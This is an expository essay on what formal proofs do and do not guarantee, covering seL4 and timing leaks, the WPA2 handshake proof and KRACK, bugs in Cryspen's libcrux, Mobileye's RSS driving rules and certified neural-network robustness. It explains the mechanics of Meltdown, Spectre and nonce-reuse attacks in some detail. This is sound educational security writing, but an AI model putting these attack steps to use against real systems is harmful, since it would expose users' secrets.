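The processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data, can cause such a leak. Suppose a spy program fills the cache with its own data, and then a second program reads a memory location that depends on a secret key. This read pushes some of the spy's data out of the cache. When the spy program reads its data again, the missing entries take longer to load, and their positions reveal part of the key. Both programs have computed the right results and accessed only the memory they were allowed to.

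In January 2018 researchers disclosed two families of processor flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, that made such channels much more dangerous. To save time, modern processors start executing instructions before determining whether those instructions should run. If they should not have run, the processor discards the results, but traces of the work remain in the cache.

A Meltdown attack uses these traces to read the kernel's memory on affected processors. The attacking program tries to read a forbidden byte with value *b*, from 0 to 255. Before the processor blocks this, the next instruction reads position 4096 × *b* of the attacker's array. The processor then cancels both instructions. The program times a read at each of the 256 possible positions, and the one fast read reveals *b*. It can repeat this for any number of bytes. In a Spectre attack, the attacker instead trains the processor to predict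 wrongly while running the victim's code, so that the victim's code leaves the traces.

Neither attack makes the kernel return a wrong result, so the functional correctness theorem still holds. The confidentiality theorem also holds, because it covers only the channels in the hardware model. *What the Proofs Assume* says of the assumption that the model captures every relevant channel: "We know this not to be the case." The proof covers information stored inside the kernel but not timing. A person who reads "proved to enforce confidentiality" as "secrets cannot leak" is applying a result about the model to the running system, and would find the correction only on the assumptions page.

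In response to the 2018 flaws, the developers added build options for x86 processors that counter particular attacks. Some remove most of the kernel from the memory map while applications run, and others limit how one program's branch predictions can affect another program.

The more general response is called time protection. In *Time Protection* (2019), Qian Ge, Heiser and colleagues argue that a kernel should prevent interference through timing as systematically as interference through memory. In their version of seL4, different security domains use separate portions of the shared cache, and each domain has its own copy of the kernel. When the processor switches domains, the kernel clears the caches and predictors that it cannot divide. It then waits until a fixed time has passed, which hides how long the clearing took.

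This works only if the processor offers a way to clear all of that hidden state. The same group had tested common processors and found that they did not, and called for a new contract between hardware and software. Nils Wistoff and colleagues (2021) later added a clearing instruction to an open-source RISC-V processor, which closed the channels they measured.

In *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019), Heiser, Klein and Toby Murray argue that time protection could be proved without an exact model of how long every instruction takes, which manufacturers do not publish. The proof would instead show that the kernel divides or clears every piece of hardware state that can affect timing, and that it always waits long enough. It would still have to assume that the list of such state is complete, and Spectre and Meltdown had shown how easily designers can overlook some of it. As of March 2026, according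 to Heiser, seL4's verification could not rule out timing leaks, and work on the problem was continuing.

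## Verified cryptography in the WPA2 handshake and the libcrux library

The model behind seL4's confidentiality proof leaves out timing. Similarly, the model behind an older proof about Wi-Fi left out the moment when a device starts using a new encryption key.

### The WPA2 proof and key reinstallation

WPA2 is the security standard that has protected most Wi-Fi networks since the mid-2000s. When a phone joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point, called the four-way handshake. Both sides already hold a secret, which on a home network comes from the password. Each contributes a random number, and both compute a session key from the secret and the two numbers. With the third message, the access point shows that it has the same key. The phone sends the fourth message and installs the key, which means it starts using the key to encrypt data.

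*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (Changhua He and colleagues, 2005) proves that the session key stays secret between the two sides of the handshake, and that when one side finishes, the other has taken part in the same exchange. The proof assumes that the cryptography is unbreakable and that no outsider knows the original secret. It covers the protocol described in the standard, not the software that implements it.

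Twelve years later, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, showed how to decrypt WPA2 traffic without learning the key. The attack became known as KRACK. WPA2 numbers the packets it sends and uses each packet's number in encrypting it. A number used like this is called a nonce, and it must never occur twice with the same key. The key and the nonce together determine a keystream *S*, and the ciphertext of a packet *P* is *C* = *P* ⊕ *S*, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. If two packets have the same nonce, they also have the same *S*, so

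*C*₁ ⊕ *C*₂ = *P*₁ ⊕ *P*₂.

An attacker who can guess one of the packets can then work out the other.

Radio messages often get lost, so the access point resends its third message if no reply arrives. An attacker within range can trigger this by holding back the phone's reply. When a vulnerable phone received the third message again, it reinstalled the same key and reset its packet number, so the next packets reused old nonces.

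Vanhoef and Piessens pointed out that their attack doesn't contradict the 2005 theorem. The attacker never learns the session key and can't impersonate either side in a handshake. But the model didn't define when a device should install the key, so the theorem didn't rule out installing it twice.

In 2002 Jakob Jonsson proved that WPA2's main encryption mode is secure as long as no nonce repeats under the same key. The handshake theorem did not establish that condition, so anyone who combined the two results and concluded that WPA2 was proven secure was relying on a step that nobody had proved.

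The repair stops devices from resetting the packet number when they receive the third message again. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, by Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger (2020), then presented a model detailed enough to show the attack, covering key installation, packet numbers, repeated messages and the handshake's interaction with data encryption. They used the proof tool Tamarin to show that the repaired protocol meets its security goals. This result is also about the design, so a phone whose software departs from it can still be vulnerable.

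### libcrux and the claims for it

Cryspen, a Paris company that specialises in formal verification, proves properties of code as well as protocols. Its cryptographic library, libcrux, is written in the programming language Rust. Its most relevant parts here are ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key, and ML-DSA, a method for signing data. Both are US standards (FIPS 203 and FIPS 204) that cryptographers expect to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

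Some of libcrux comes from HACL*, an older verified library. For the newer algorithms, Cryspen's programmers write Rust directly, and a tool called hax translates it into the language of the proof assistant F*. The programmers state in F* what each function should do, and F* passes most of the proof steps to an automatic solver.

Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) quotes Cryspen as advertising "the highest level of assurance". Cryspen's technical pages are more restrained. Cryspen titles its documentation page for *libcrux 0.0.4* "The Formally Verified Cryptography Library", but warns there that the library is in pre-release and asks anyone who wants to use it in production to get in touch first. The ML-KEM package description, reproduced in Rust Digger's *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024), lists the portable code and the Intel AVX2 code for several tasks as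 formally verified, along with the generic code for the high-level algorithms. It does not list the separate version for Arm's Neon instructions as verified.

The messaging service Signal uses this ML-KEM code in its post-quantum ratchet, a mechanism that keeps replacing the keys during a conversation. *Signal Protocol and Post-Quantum Ratchets* (Connell and Schmidt, 2025) announced the ratchet in October 2025. *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, published the same day by Cryspen's co-founder, Karthikeyan Bhargavan (2025), described the ML-KEM implementation as "formally verified for panic-freedom, functional correctness, and secret independence". Panic-freedom means that the program never aborts with an error, and secret independence is meant to prevent timing leaks. Bhargavan did not limit the claim to particular modules.

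Nadim Kobeissi began publishing bugs in Cryspen's libraries in February 2026. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and in hpke-rs, another Cryspen library, and describes eleven as new. Nine of the thirteen are in unverified code and four are in formally verified specification or proof code. The latest of the paper's sixteen revisions dates from 25 June 2026.

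Both sides have money at stake. Kobeissi's consultancy, Symbolic Software, sells security audits and formal verification, and in May 2026 it released a competitor to hpke-rs. Cryspen also sells verification, and its *EIC Transition* (2026) announces a European grant to build a commercial product on hax. In June 2026 Cryspen moved its cryptographic engineering into a spin-off called CE Labs, according to its *Announcing CE Labs* (2026). Later versions of Kobeissi's texts call the whole company CE Labs.

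### Bugs in the unverified code

Someone other than Kobeissi found the best-documented bug. Some Arm processors have an instruction that XORs two 64-bit words and rotates the result. SHA-3, a function that turns any input into a scrambled string of bits, can run faster with this instruction. For Arm processors without it, libcrux had a substitute in ordinary code, which Cryspen had not verified. According to GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025), the substitute passed on the wrong arguments and so gave wrong results.

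ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use SHA-3 to expand a short random seed into the many numbers they calculate with. On the affected processors, those numbers were wrong, which led to wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures. In November 2025, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda noticed that the same seed produced different public keys on an Arm server and on an Apple computer. Cryspen fixed the bug in version 0.0.4.

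Proofs about code that uses SHA-3 can be valid and still fail to prevent this, because they rely on the assumption that the underlying basic operations behave as described. That assumption was false on these processors, and running the same test on two machines was enough to show this.

Another of the nine bugs did reach Signal's users. Kobeissi describes it as a cross-backend endianness bug that caused real decryption failures in the post-quantum ratchet. A backend is a version of the code for one type of processor, and endianness is the order in which a computer stores the bytes of a number. If one backend writes 258, which is 1 × 256 + 2, as the bytes 1 and 2, another that reads them in reverse gets 2 × 256 + 1, which is 513. Each backend can be correct by itself, so the failure appears only when data passes between them, and a test that uses only one backend will pass.

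hpke-rs had a bug with the same effect as KRACK. It encrypts a series of messages under one key and derives each nonce from a message counter. The counter had 32 bits, so its highest value was 4,294,967,295. The code did check for overflow, but it compared the counter with a limit that a 32-bit number can never reach. In the builds that programmers use for testing, Rust would have stopped the program at the next message. In the builds that they ship, the counter silently went back to zero and the nonces started to repeat.

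An attempt to verify this counter with hax should have exposed the problem, because hax requires a proof that the result of every ordinary addition does not overflow. Symbolic Software therefore undersold formal verification when it wrote that its first findings, including this one, are not the sort of bug the method is designed to catch. Kobeissi's paper is also a little misleading when it says that all thirteen vulnerabilities "escaped formal verification", because nobody had formally verified the code that contained nine of them.

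Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) describes two bugs in the code that verifies ML-DSA signatures. One is an incorrect limit on the size of the numbers in a signature. In the variant ML-DSA-65, the encoding allows sizes up to γ₁ = 524,288, and the standard requires the verifier to reject any signature containing a number of size γ₁ − β = 524,092 or more, where β = 196. libcrux used 2γ₁ − β = 1,048,380, which is larger than any size the encoding allows, so the check could never reject anything.

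Honest signers never produce signatures over the limit, so tests with ordinary signatures would not have found this error. A dishonest signer could produce an over-limit signature that libcrux accepted and other programs rejected. The wrongly accepted values fell within a narrow range, and the post does not show that anyone could use the error to forge a signature. Cryspen corrected both bugs on 4 March 2026 and credited the discoverer.

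### A wrong constant in the specification

The four remaining errors are harder to classify because the code that runs was correct. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* describes three of them.

ML-KEM calculates with whole numbers modulo *q* = 3329. To save space, the sender compresses some of these numbers to *d* bits and the receiver decompresses them. FIPS 203 defines the decompressed value of *y* as *q* · *y* / 2^*d*, rounded to the nearest whole number. A program can round to the nearest number by adding half the divisor before it divides and drops the remainder:

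Decompress(*y*) = ⌊(*q* · *y* + 2^(*d*−1)) / 2^*d*⌋

In the F* specification, the constant 1664 stood in place of 2^(*d*−1). Compression divides by 3329, so 1664 is the right constant there, and the author had apparently used it for both operations. The results differ:

| *d* | *y* | Cryspen's specification | FIPS 203 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 832 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2496 | 1665 |
| 4 | 0 | 104 | 0 |
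| 10 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rows for *d* = 1 matter most, because ML-KEM uses them to encode the bits of the message. A 0 should become 0 and a 1 should become 1665, about half of 3329. Encryption adds noise, and the receiver picks whichever of the two values is closer, so it reads anything from 0 to 832 as a 0. In the faulty specification a 0 became 832, so even slight upward noise would have turned it into a 1. A program that followed this specification would almost certainly have failed its first decryption test.

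The specification disagrees with the standard on every input when *d* is 1, 4, 5 or 10. When *d* is 11, the two constants differ by only 640 and the divisor is 2,048, so the results agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, including zero. Symbolic Software therefore overstates the error slightly when it reports disagreement on every input for all the values of *d* that ML-KEM uses.

The Rust code used the correct constant, so it did not meet the wrong definition. A sound checker could not have accepted a proof that it did, and attempting the proof would have exposed the mistake. This contradicts Symbolic Software's warning that completed proofs would have shown the code to be correct against the wrong definition. F* never attempted the proof because Cryspen's build system lists the module with the encryption code as admitted, meaning that it accepts the module's proofs without checking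 them. The wrong constant had been in the file since August 2024. Meanwhile, Cryspen's status document listed the module as fully verified, including for correctness.

### Three more errors in specifications and proofs

Cryspen's ML-KEM specification had a second mistake, in a different file. ML-KEM stores polynomials either as a list of coefficients or as the result of a number-theoretic transform (NTT), which makes multiplication faster. Adding a polynomial in one form to one in the other gives a meaningless result. The specification of encryption did this in one place because it left out the conversion back to coefficients. The Rust code included the conversion, and an English comment beside it described the step correctly, but the formal annotation on the same function repeated the mistake.

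The third error was in a proof about reading 12-bit numbers from a string of bytes. Such numbers run from 0 to 4095, but a supporting lemma stated that each fits in a single bit, which is false and so cannot be proved. Someone had probably copied the lemma from the 1-bit version and forgotten to change the bound. The error went undetected because the module was on a list of slow modules, whose proofs the build system skips unless someone changes a setting. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automated process that changed this setting. The status document listed the module as fully verified, while a comment at the top of the file gave its status as "Lax".

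The last error concerns the AVX2 version of ML-DSA. A definition that should have multiplied *x* by *y* multiplied *x* by itself. An annotation hides this definition from the solver, which instead uses a few statements about the operation, such as that multiplying by a power of two shifts the bits to the left. Nobody had proved these statements, so they are axioms, and they are true of multiplication but false of the definition.

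Symbolic Software's conclusion that the solver would accept incorrect code as correct goes further than its evidence. A proof that uses only these axioms, and not the definition, would still be right about the processor, which does multiply *x* by *y*. A proof that uses both the axioms and the definition could derive a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. The post does not identify a proof in libcrux that does so.

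In all four cases the mistake was in the formal description and the running code was correct, as with the errors Cohn found in VIPER's descriptions. Here, though, a build that checked every proof should have caught at least three of the four mistakes.

### Cryspen's reply

A week after Kobeissi's first post, Bhargavan (2026) answered for the company in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He wrote that Cryspen had verified many core modules of ML-KEM and ML-DSA but not all the code in libcrux. The guarantees cover only the verified modules, and users also have to trust hax, F*, the Rust compiler and the system libraries. Cryspen does not prove that the compiled program is free of timing leaks, because a compiler can reintroduce them. He said the documentation in each package recorded what was proved, and that Cryspen had begun revising its documentation to make these limits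 clearer.

Bhargavan supported his argument with the record of HACL*, which he had also worked on. HACL* contains about 135,000 lines of code generated from 245,000 lines of verified F*, plus 1,800 lines of supporting C code that had no proofs. In nine years of use, its developers twice found bugs in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the small unverified part, for example in how it handled byte order. (lean-zip, a compression program that AI wrote and verified, also had bugs outside the verified part.) Verification helps reviewers if most bugs turn up in 1,800 lines, because they then know where to look.

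He acknowledged two bugs in libcrux. One was the faulty SHA-3 substitute he had written, which never ran on the newer Arm machines he used for testing. The other was in an unverified wrapper around HACL* code. He wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" and invited readers to report any. Symbolic Software objected that he had left out four of its findings, including the repeating nonces in hpke-rs, and responded to the invitation by citing the three errors in ML-KEM's specifications and proofs.

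Bhargavan's sentence is defensible if "verified code" means Rust code for which F* has checked a complete proof, since none of the thirteen findings shows that such code gives a wrong result. But the status document counted other modules as verified too, so a customer who relied on it believed that F* had checked proofs that the build system had skipped. Bhargavan also wrote that every change must pass a fresh verification of all the code before Cryspen accepts it, which is hard to reconcile with a build that skips slow modules by default.

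Cryspen, which has since renamed itself pereq, lists eight later posts on its blog. None of their titles mentions a reply to the four disputed findings.

The two sides also disagreed about how to disclose the bugs. Symbolic Software says Cryspen blocked its account on the code-sharing site GitHub and rejected its fixes, then adopted them under the chief executive's name. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post strongly on Kobeissi's side, quotes Bhargavan as telling *The Register* that "we did not do great with these advisories". It adds that Cryspen submitted its own advisories in March 2026. Briefly's *Cryptographer fights RustSec ban over bug reports* quotes a critic who thought Kobeissi's conduct had never seemed "in good faith or proportional". Valsorda also criticised Kobeissi's conduct but accepted that the nonce bug seemed to be a valid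 security issue.

A further advisory, Lutra Security's *libcrux before 0.0.6 Cryptographic Implementation Bug Fixes* (19 August 2026), records faults in three libcrux packages, with a severity score of 8.7 out of 10. One fault, which Symbolic Software had reported, meant that a single malformed message could crash a program because an unverified wrapper mishandled an error from the verified code beneath it.

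### The comparison with Amazon

Kobeissi sorts the failures into five types and uses them to compare libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic library. He finds the same types in both, so the problems are not unique to Cryspen. The projects differ in how they manage these failures: how systematically they document what they have proved, whether they run the proofs automatically, and how clearly they tell users what the proofs cover.

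bshastry's *Roughly one in twelve* notes that Amazon uses code from the open-source project mlkem-native for ML-KEM. The project's maintainers publish a list of what their proofs do not cover, such as the versions for RISC-V and PowerPC processors. They also admit that a function could be left without a specification, because no automatic check looks for missing ones. Such a list lets buyers see whether the proofs cover the version for their own processor.

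### The translation from Rust to F*

Even a complete, fully checked F* proof applies to hax's translation of the Rust program, not to the program itself, so hax is part of the trusted computing base. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) examines hax's 35 transformation steps and demonstrates gaps with five small programs he wrote for the purpose. These programs do not demonstrate bugs in libcrux.

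Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* gives ChaCha20 as one example. This cipher repeatedly rotates 32-bit words by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. hax's F* library declares that a rotation takes a word and a number and returns a word, but does not specify which word. F* would therefore also accept rotations by 15, 11, 7 and 6 places, which would produce a different and weaker cipher. In practice a programmer would soon notice, because the output would no longer match the standard test values for ChaCha20.

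Another example is a key-generation function that sets a bit it should clear. The programmer then adds a command telling F* to assume that the bit is clear. This assumption contradicts the code, so F* can prove anything about the rest of the function and reports success. Ordinary tests also pass, because the resulting keys still produce valid signatures. The command lets programmers state facts that F* cannot work out, and Kobeissi himself classes it as a feature. Reviewers of such a proof have to read the assumptions as carefully as the theorem.

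Kobeissi also reports that hax works as claimed for simple code, such as arithmetic with explicit bounds and loops that run a fixed number of times. He considers two of the gaps fundamental to the way hax translates Rust, and names another tool, Aeneas, as an example of the approach that would close them. Cryspen's *hax 0.4* (2026) introduces a route that bypasses the old translation engine and uses Aeneas to produce code for the proof assistant Lean. Cryspen has since used this route to verify an implementation of SHA-3 for small devices.

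## Mobileye's driving rules and the claim of provable safety

A proof that a car drives safely has to describe how the road and other drivers behave, whereas a proof about a cryptographic library can treat the outside world as a supply of inputs. The proofs that some researchers propose for advanced AI would also have to describe how the system's surroundings behave. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a well-known attempt at such a proof for cars. It comes from Mobileye, which makes cameras and software for driver assistance and which Intel bought in 2017. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents RSS as a mathematical version of the legal duty of care, which requires people to act with reasonable care when they could harm others.

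RSS is a set of rules for driving decisions. The proof assumes that the car's hardware and software work without error, so it does not cover the code that carries out the rules.

### Why Mobileye wanted a proof

Developers usually cite the miles a self-driving car has driven as evidence that it is safe. American drivers have a fatal accident about once in a million hours of driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer, which means one fatal accident in a billion hours. At 30 miles an hour, a billion hours is 30 billion miles.

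Even a perfect record over that distance would be weak evidence. If the probability of a fatal accident is *p* per hour, the chance of driving 1/*p* hours without one is (1 − *p*)^(1/*p*), or about 37% when *p* is small. The count would also have to restart after every change to the planning software. Simulation does not solve the problem, because a simulator that is accurate for one way of driving may not predict how people react to another.

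No car can avoid every crash. A car surrounded by traffic can do nothing if another car swerves into it. Mobileye's researchers therefore tried to guarantee that their car would never *cause* an accident.

### Safe distance and proper response

The best-known rule requires a car to stay far enough behind the one in front to stop in time if that car brakes hard. The minimum gap is

*d* = *v*_r·ρ + *a*·ρ²/2 + (*v*_r + *a*·ρ)²/(2·*b*_min) − *v*_f²/(2·*b*_max),

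or zero if this is negative. The symbols mean the following:

- *v*_r and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- *a* is the most that the rear car may accelerate during the response time.
- *b*_min is the least braking that the rear car applies afterwards.
- *b*_max is the hardest braking that the rule expects from the front car.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The formula subtracts the front car's braking distance because the front car also moves forward while it stops.

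Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b*_min = 4 m/s² and *b*_max = 8 m/s². Then

*d* = 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.3 ≈ 79 m.

The two-second rule that many human drivers learn would give 60 m.

A similar formula gives the minimum sideways distance. A situation counts as dangerous only if both distances are too short, since two cars must be close in both directions to collide. Each car must then make what RSS calls the proper response. When one car follows another, the rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* for ρ seconds and must then brake at no less than *b*_min until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The front car must not brake harder than *b*_max. Other rules cover right of way, blind spots and swerving to avoid a crash.

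### What the theorem guarantees

The proof is by induction over time. It covers a car that reacts within ρ seconds, keeps to the limits on speed, acceleration and braking, and makes the proper response whenever a situation is dangerous. The car starts at a standstill or in a situation that is not dangerous. At every later moment, either the situation is still not dangerous, so there is no collision, or it became dangerous at some point and the car has responded properly ever since. In the second case, the paper concludes, "either there is no collision, or it is not of our responsibility."

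The argument works for any number of neighbouring cars, because braking in both directions satisfies all the constraints at once. A car can therefore check each neighbour separately instead of working through every possible future.

But the theorem guarantees less than "provably safe" suggests. RSS defines the car responsible for a crash as the one that failed to respond properly, so a car that always responds properly is never responsible, by definition. The more substantial result is that two cars do not collide if both respond properly. It follows that nobody would crash if every road user obeyed the rules, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "utopia", but one manufacturer cannot bring this about. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) explicitly states that the proof needs constraints on all traffic participants,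 not only the car in question.

The paper gives examples of crashes for which an RSS car is not to blame. If a pedestrian steps off the pavement against a red light when the car is already too close to stop, the car is not responsible for hitting them. It may therefore approach such a crossing at normal speed.

An October 2018 revision describes a crash for which neither colliding car is responsible. One car follows another at a safe distance. The car in front swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle, and the follower, which has no room to swerve, hits the stationary vehicle. RSS allows the follower to assume that the car in front is keeping its own safe distance. The driver in front breaks that rule but is not in the collision.

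These exceptions are reasonable. The paper calculates that a car that allowed for a child running out from behind any parked car would have to drive at less than 1 m/s, slower than walking. Courts also distinguish between drivers who cause accidents and drivers who are only involved in them. But a passenger who reads "provably safe" is likely to think the car won't be in a crash, when the claim is only that it won't be to blame for one.

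The original proof was also less rigorous than the machine-checked proofs of seL4. It left out blind spots and roads without lanes, and the paper called the extension to them "tedious but straightforward". *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later used the proof assistant KeYmaera X to give a machine-checked proof of the rules for cars driving one behind the other.

### Wet roads, hills and ice

Now suppose that the road in the example is wet and the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s². The required gap becomes

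15 + 0.25 + 160.2 − 56.3 ≈ 119 m.

A car that kept the "proved" gap of 79 m would hit the stopped car in front at 15.5 m/s, or about 56 km/h. If the rain also weakens the front car's braking in the same proportion, to 6 m/s², the required gap is about 100 m, so 79 m is still too short.

The proof is valid in both cases, but it assumes that the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² or more, which the car can't do on this road. The theorem doesn't even guarantee that the car is free of blame, because a car that brakes at 3 m/s² has not made the proper response.

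Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated this and allow different parameters for wet, icy and snowy roads. The car then has to know what kind of road it is on. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines how difficult that is. Intel funded the work and employed Weast, but the results cast doubt on the idea of a general proof.

They confirmed the distance formula for common situations and then looked at the physics behind its braking terms. Tyres can slow a car only as much as friction allows, and on a downhill slope gravity pulls against them. If μ is the coefficient of friction, θ the angle of the slope and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, the greatest possible deceleration is

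*g*·(μ·cos θ − sin θ).

With μ = 0.4, this is about 3.9 m/s² on a level road and 2.9 m/s² on a 10% downhill slope. A hill alone can therefore reduce braking about as much as the rain in the example. In a bend, the tyres also use some of their grip to turn the car.

Even an accurate average for the road would not be enough. The front car may brake on a cleared track through the snow while the car behind, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice. The front car's braking ability is also unknown. It may stop faster than *b*_max if it has better tyres or if a boulder falls in front of it.

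A car that always assumed the worst would hardly be usable. Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap needed between two cars travelling at 25 m/s. If both can brake at 1 *g* or more, about 49 m is enough. If the rear car is on ice and the front car has full grip, the gap has to be 727 m, which other drivers would not tolerate on a dry summer day.

They propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow sets, such as flat dry motorway or icy hill, each with its own limits and its own proof. The car would switch between them using weather reports, maps and its own measurements. Near a bridge in almost freezing weather, for example, it would adopt the limits for ice before detecting any. Each proof would still hold only if the car had chosen the right set. They admit that this can look like "shuffling uncertainty around", but it at least separates what engineers can prove from what they must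 estimate.

Koopman and colleagues also found that the proof of the distance formula relies on an assumption missing from the statement of the original result, that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car. Suppose instead that a car that can brake at 8 m/s² follows a truck that can manage only 4, with the other values as before. The formula gives a negative number, so the required gap is zero. But the car needs about 1.9 m, because it keeps gaining on the truck during its response time and for a moment afterwards. The formula compares only where the two vehicles stop, so it misses a collision before they stop. They added a second formula for such cases.

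### Sensor errors

The rules also depend on correct inputs. The paper calls Mobileye's driving policy "provably safe, in the sense that it won't lead to accidents" for which the car is to blame, but adds that hardware failures, software bugs and sensing mistakes could still cause such accidents. Its target is fewer than one such accident per billion hours of driving. At that rate, ten million cars, each driven 300 hours a year, would cause up to three a year.

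Testing for a billion hours is impractical, so Mobileye's researchers propose three separate sensing systems that decide by majority. Each system may miss a real danger or report one that does not exist. Let *p* be an upper limit on the probability of each kind of mistake. Suppose that any two systems make the same kind of mistake together at most *c* times as often as they would if their mistakes were independent. There are three pairs of systems and two kinds of mistake, so the probability that the majority is wrong is at most 6*cp*². If *p* = 10⁻⁵ and *c* = 1, this limit is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target. The researchers conclude that about 100,000 hours of data would be enough to test each system.

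If *c* is 10, however, the limit rises to 6 × 10⁻⁹ and no longer guarantees that the target is met. The paper argues that *c* should be small because the sensors have different weaknesses. Bad weather affects cameras, while stray metal objects cause radar errors. Fog may make a camera miss a car and a laser scanner detect one that isn't there.

This is plausible, but it is not a measurement, and testing each system separately cannot show how often two of them fail together. Measuring that directly would take about as much driving as the method was supposed to avoid. Correct perception is therefore an assumption that sometimes fails. A safety claim for the whole car needs evidence of how often it fails, and the theorem cannot provide that evidence.

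### How Mobileye has worded the claim

The October 2017 announcement, which the Edge AI and Vision Alliance reposted, had the headline "Intel and Mobileye Offer Formula to Prove Safety of Autonomous Vehicles". Its text was more careful, promising a car that "does not cause accidents for which it can be blamed". Engadget's *Intel proposes a mathematical formula for self-driving car safety* (2017) put "prove" in quotation marks. Highways Magazine quoted Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive and one of the paper's authors, as saying that self-driving cars "cannot avoid accidents due to actions beyond their control". Readers who got past the headline could therefore learn the claim's main limit, but not how much depended on the road surface.

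A month later, Shashua (2017), in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, described RSS as a catalyst for discussion between industry and regulators. Mobileye's *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS* (2023) calls it an "open, comprehensive, and verifiable mathematical model". "Verifiable" is fair, because anyone can check a car against the rules, but the analysis of hills and ice makes "comprehensive" harder to defend.

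Mobileye's undated page *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* presents RSS more modestly, as a way for industry and government to agree on what safe driving means. But on another page, online in August 2026, Mobileye still claims more than the theorem proves. It writes that self-driving cars will have to be cautious near blind spots "to ensure safety for all".

Researchers sometimes leave out a condition of the claim too. An academic introduction, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), describes rules "compliance with which guarantees collision avoidance as a mathematical theorem". The guarantee holds only if the other road users comply as well.

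### Parameters that regulators can set

Defenders of RSS can reply that every method of judging a car's safety makes assumptions, and that RSS states many of its own as a few numbers that anyone can inspect. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help choose these numbers. If a regulator thinks that cars may brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, changing that number in the formula increases the gap in the example from 79 m to about 90 m. After a crash, investigators can use recorded speeds and distances to check whether the car responded properly. A neural network that has learned its following distance from data does not allow these adjustments and checks.

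RSS can also supervise an unverified planner. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a design in which a complex controller normally drives the car, and a simple one takes over and carries out the proper response if the distance becomes unsafe. The safety proof then doesn't need to cover how the complex controller makes its decisions.

This is a strong argument for RSS as a standard of conduct, but it applies better to some parameters than to others. A regulator can set *b*_max by decree because the paper describes it as a limit on reasonable behaviour, not on what is physically possible. But a particular car must actually be able to achieve *b*_min on a particular road, and a regulator can only demand evidence that it can.

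Standards bodies have adopted RSS to different degrees. According to Mobileye, a 2019 standard from the China ITS Industry Alliance uses the RSS definitions of minimum safe distance, dangerous situation and proper response. IEEE 2846, published in 2022, adopts the more general idea that developers should state their safety model's assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users. It identifies the assumptions developers should consider, such as how hard the car in front may brake, but does not set their values or require the RSS formula. A manufacturer can therefore follow IEEE 2846 without proving anything about its cars.

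## Neural networks certified as robust

Mobileye's safety proof assumes that the car perceives its surroundings correctly. Cars usually recognise pedestrians and traffic signs with neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts until the program does well on a set of examples. Nobody can write down exactly which images show a pedestrian, so there is no specification against which to prove that a network recognises pedestrians. Researchers prove narrower properties instead, and call networks that have them "verified", "certified" or "provably robust".

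The best-known of these properties is robustness to small changes in the input. A change too slight for a person to notice can change the label a network gives an image. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

### What a certificate establishes

Let *N*(*x*) be the label that a network *N* gives to an input *x*. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, call the network δ-locally robust at *x* if

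for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖∞ ≤ δ, *N*(*x*′) = *N*(*x*).

Here ‖*x*′ − *x*‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the input, and δ is the radius. In a colour image the numbers are the amounts of red, green and blue in each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. A radius of 2/255 lets each number rise or fall by at most 2.

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers per image. Within this radius each number can take up to five whole-number values, which gives up to 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷, different images, far too many to test one by one.

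A verifier calculates with ranges of values. Suppose a tiny network gives "cat" the score *x*₁ + *x*₂ and "dog" the score *x*₁. For the input *x*₁ = 60, *x*₂ = 25, cat wins by 85 to 60. If each input number can change by up to 10, the cat score lies between 65 and 105 and the dog score between 50 and 70. Cat still always wins, because its score is higher by *x*₂, which is at least 15, but the two ranges overlap, so they don't prove this. The verifier can then split the range of *x*₁. When *x*₁ is between 50 and 60, cat scores at least 65 and dog at most 60. When *x*₁ is between 60 and 70, cat scores at least 75 and dog at most 70. Cat wins in both halves, so the network is robust to these changes at this input.

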